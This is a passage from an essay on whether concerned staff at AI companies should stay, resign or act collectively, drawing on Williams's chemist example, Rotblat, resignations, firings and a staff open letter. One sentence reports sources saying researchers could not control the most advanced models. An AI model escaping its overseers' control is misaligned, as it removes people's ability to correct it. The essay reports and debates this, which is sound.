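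Employees might influence decisions such as Anthropic's draft federal bill, described in the section on timing, from inside the company. Wiblin objects that orders to halt a model would expire after 45 days and that the draft seems designed to stop states from issuing their own. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin doesn't think the changes go far enough and urges staff to complain, because he expects the policy team to see reason if staff keep up the pressure. He also says that the company had promoted the bill in private, which made it hard for employees to object.

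An employee who stays can also be dismissed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to his account, quoted in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), managers told him, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was that he kept raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation found all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

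Outsiders can't tell who is right because the company hasn't published its evidence. But if the remaining staff believe Korbak, many will keep quiet and so lose some of the influence that was supposed to justify their staying.

Some critics accept that worried people may work at AI companies as long as they say publicly that they would prefer a coordinated halt. Otherwise, these critics argue, their presence suggests to outsiders that scientists have the danger under control. The usual reply is that employees who speak out annoy the managers they hope to persuade. Hubinger's case suggests that this isn't always a serious obstacle, since he publicly agreed with Coxon and apparently kept his job. A junior researcher at another company may not be treated as tolerantly.

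The bigger problem with saving influence for later is that an employee may never use it, because each compromise is small and she can always expect a more important decision later. She can protect herself by writing down now what would make her resign, such as the company using a model internally without the tests it had promised, and giving the list to a friend. She should also allow for the bias toward staying that her pay and friendships create.

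### Complicity and the reluctant chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work to support his family. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that people who judge actions only by their consequences would find it obvious that George should accept. He objected that this view ignores each person's special responsibility for their own actions.

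Ordinary morality partly supports Williams's view. A man who steals a car is still a thief even if another thief would have taken it a minute later. In the same way, a pre-training researcher who thinks her company is wrongly endangering everyone can't excuse her work by showing that her resignation would change nothing. She needs a reason to believe that staying does some good.

Complicity is a strong reason for an employee to leave, but she might have a stronger reason to stay. Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George could take the job and quietly make sure that the weapons never worked, it would be rather self-indulgent to refuse in order to keep his conscience clear. The more lives are at stake, the more the consequences should count compared with his conscience.

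An employee has the strongest reason to resign if she makes models more capable, believes the company is imposing an unjustified risk, and either has no influence or doesn't use it. A colleague who sincerely believes the race argument is in a different position, though he could be wrong. A safety researcher whose tests uncover real problems has much less reason to resign, and her departure might do harm.

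### What a resignation can tell people

The public learns much more from some resignations than from others. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, left in September 2026. Asianet Newsable quotes him as calling the understanding of how to train AI systems to want what people want "extremely rudimentary" and urging companies to end their "manic race". Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the published Palisade interviews, says he left because AI development needs real government oversight. Their reasons deserve attention, but an outsider could have held the same opinions.

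David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October was more informative. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, and he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft safe or running nuclear reactors. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and adopt the layers of precaution used in those industries. According to Zvi, Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, so readers who reject that fear can still accept his criticism. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism substantial and correct.

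Robinson admitted that leaving OpenAI with a warning had become "something of a cliché", but a specific observation like his is useful no matter how many people have resigned before him. He could perhaps have published it while still employed, but readers might then have wondered how much OpenAI had made him leave out. The public learns nothing from a silent resignation, and the company may prefer it to an argument.

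Departures also have a downside for those left behind. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo said that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left. According to The Decoder, he said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI disbanded the team that Leike had helped lead. If the people most willing to object leave, the company becomes more united and probably less safe, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about the robotics company.

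### Rotblat and the scientists who petitioned

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he left. People often describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

His resignation did not stop the bomb, which was first tested about seven months later. It did not warn the public either, because wartime secrecy prevented him from explaining himself. Yet he took the race argument more seriously than most of the colleagues who had joined for the same reason, because he had accepted the work on a condition and stopped when it no longer held. An AI employee who stays because a reckless rival is close behind should likewise want to know how close, and be ready to leave if the rival drops out.

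Rotblat remained influential after leaving the Manhattan Project. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. If the shorter AI timelines are right, few people who resign now will have decades to campaign.

The physicist Leo Szilard stayed on the Manhattan Project. In July 1945, he and about 70 scientists at its Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless it had been told the surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through official channels and doesn't seem to have reached Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima about three weeks later.

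The petitioners had knowledge and standing because they had stayed, but by the time they used them, the bomb existed and other people controlled the decision about its use. That is a problem for anyone who stays to save her influence for the decisive moment. Two examples from a wartime military project can't show whether leaving or staying works better in general. Unlike Rotblat and Szilard, though, AI employees can explain themselves in public and look for allies at other companies.

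### Acting together

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development.

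Published counts of the signatories range from 1,171 to 1,224. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that they came from nearly a dozen firms. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic welcomed the letter. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

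Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so people could sign without believing it was already time to slow down or saying anything about extinction. This helps explain why so many signed. It also makes the letter a rather mild protest, since an Anthropic engineer risks little by signing something her chief executive has also signed.

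The letter's main achievement may be creating what John Schulman, a signatory, calls common knowledge. An engineer who privately wants a slower race may assume she is almost alone. After the letter, she knows that hundreds of people at rival companies want at least the option to slow down, and they know that she does too. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that everyone has to coordinate to slow the race because nobody is willing to stop alone.

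Several leaders then took similar positions. On the day of the press coverage, Sam Altman said that it might be necessary to pace AI development. In September, Amodei published a proposal for doing so, which Altman partly backed and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly endorsed. It's hard to know how much of this was due to the letter. The Hugging Face attack could have prompted both, and Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. The letter was addressed to the US government, which was less receptive. President Trump dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as overblown.

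The companies kept competing. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models by late November. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that at least 24 sources had told Axios that researchers couldn't control the most advanced models, and that some of them thought executives were out of touch with the danger.

One advantage of acting together over resigning individually is that it can lower the risk to each person. Suppose a company would dismiss five people to discourage a protest, however many took part. Each protester would have a 50% chance of losing her job if ten people took part, but only a 0.5% chance if 1,000 did.

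Employees can also raise the chance of success by acting together. A company can replace one researcher in a few months, but if 300 stopped work on the same day, it might have to halt a training run. But nobody wants to go first. Suppose all 300 would stop, but each only if at least 200 others did. Without coordination, none of them stops. If they all sign a pledge that takes effect once 201 people have joined, all 300 can act, and nobody has to sacrifice her job for a protest too small to work. A high threshold also guards against the unilateralist's curse, the risk that a few people who misjudge the situation will act when most of their peers would not.

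OpenAI's staff have already shown how much power they have. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back, Transformer reports. Many had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, so the board faced losing nearly the whole company, and he returned. By contrast, the safety researchers who gave up in 2024 did so one by one. But the staff used their power in 2023 to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of not being candid with it, which is a reason to doubt that employees acting together will always favour caution.

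Commenters on the plea to quit have suggested a permanent union and a strike to get staff moved from capabilities work to alignment, though one of them feared that a union would put salaries ahead of existential risk. A strike at a single company could let a rival take the lead. A pledge would have to cover several companies, with a separate threshold at each, so that none stopped alone. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would be the obvious people to ask, though some may have signed only because its demands were so modest.
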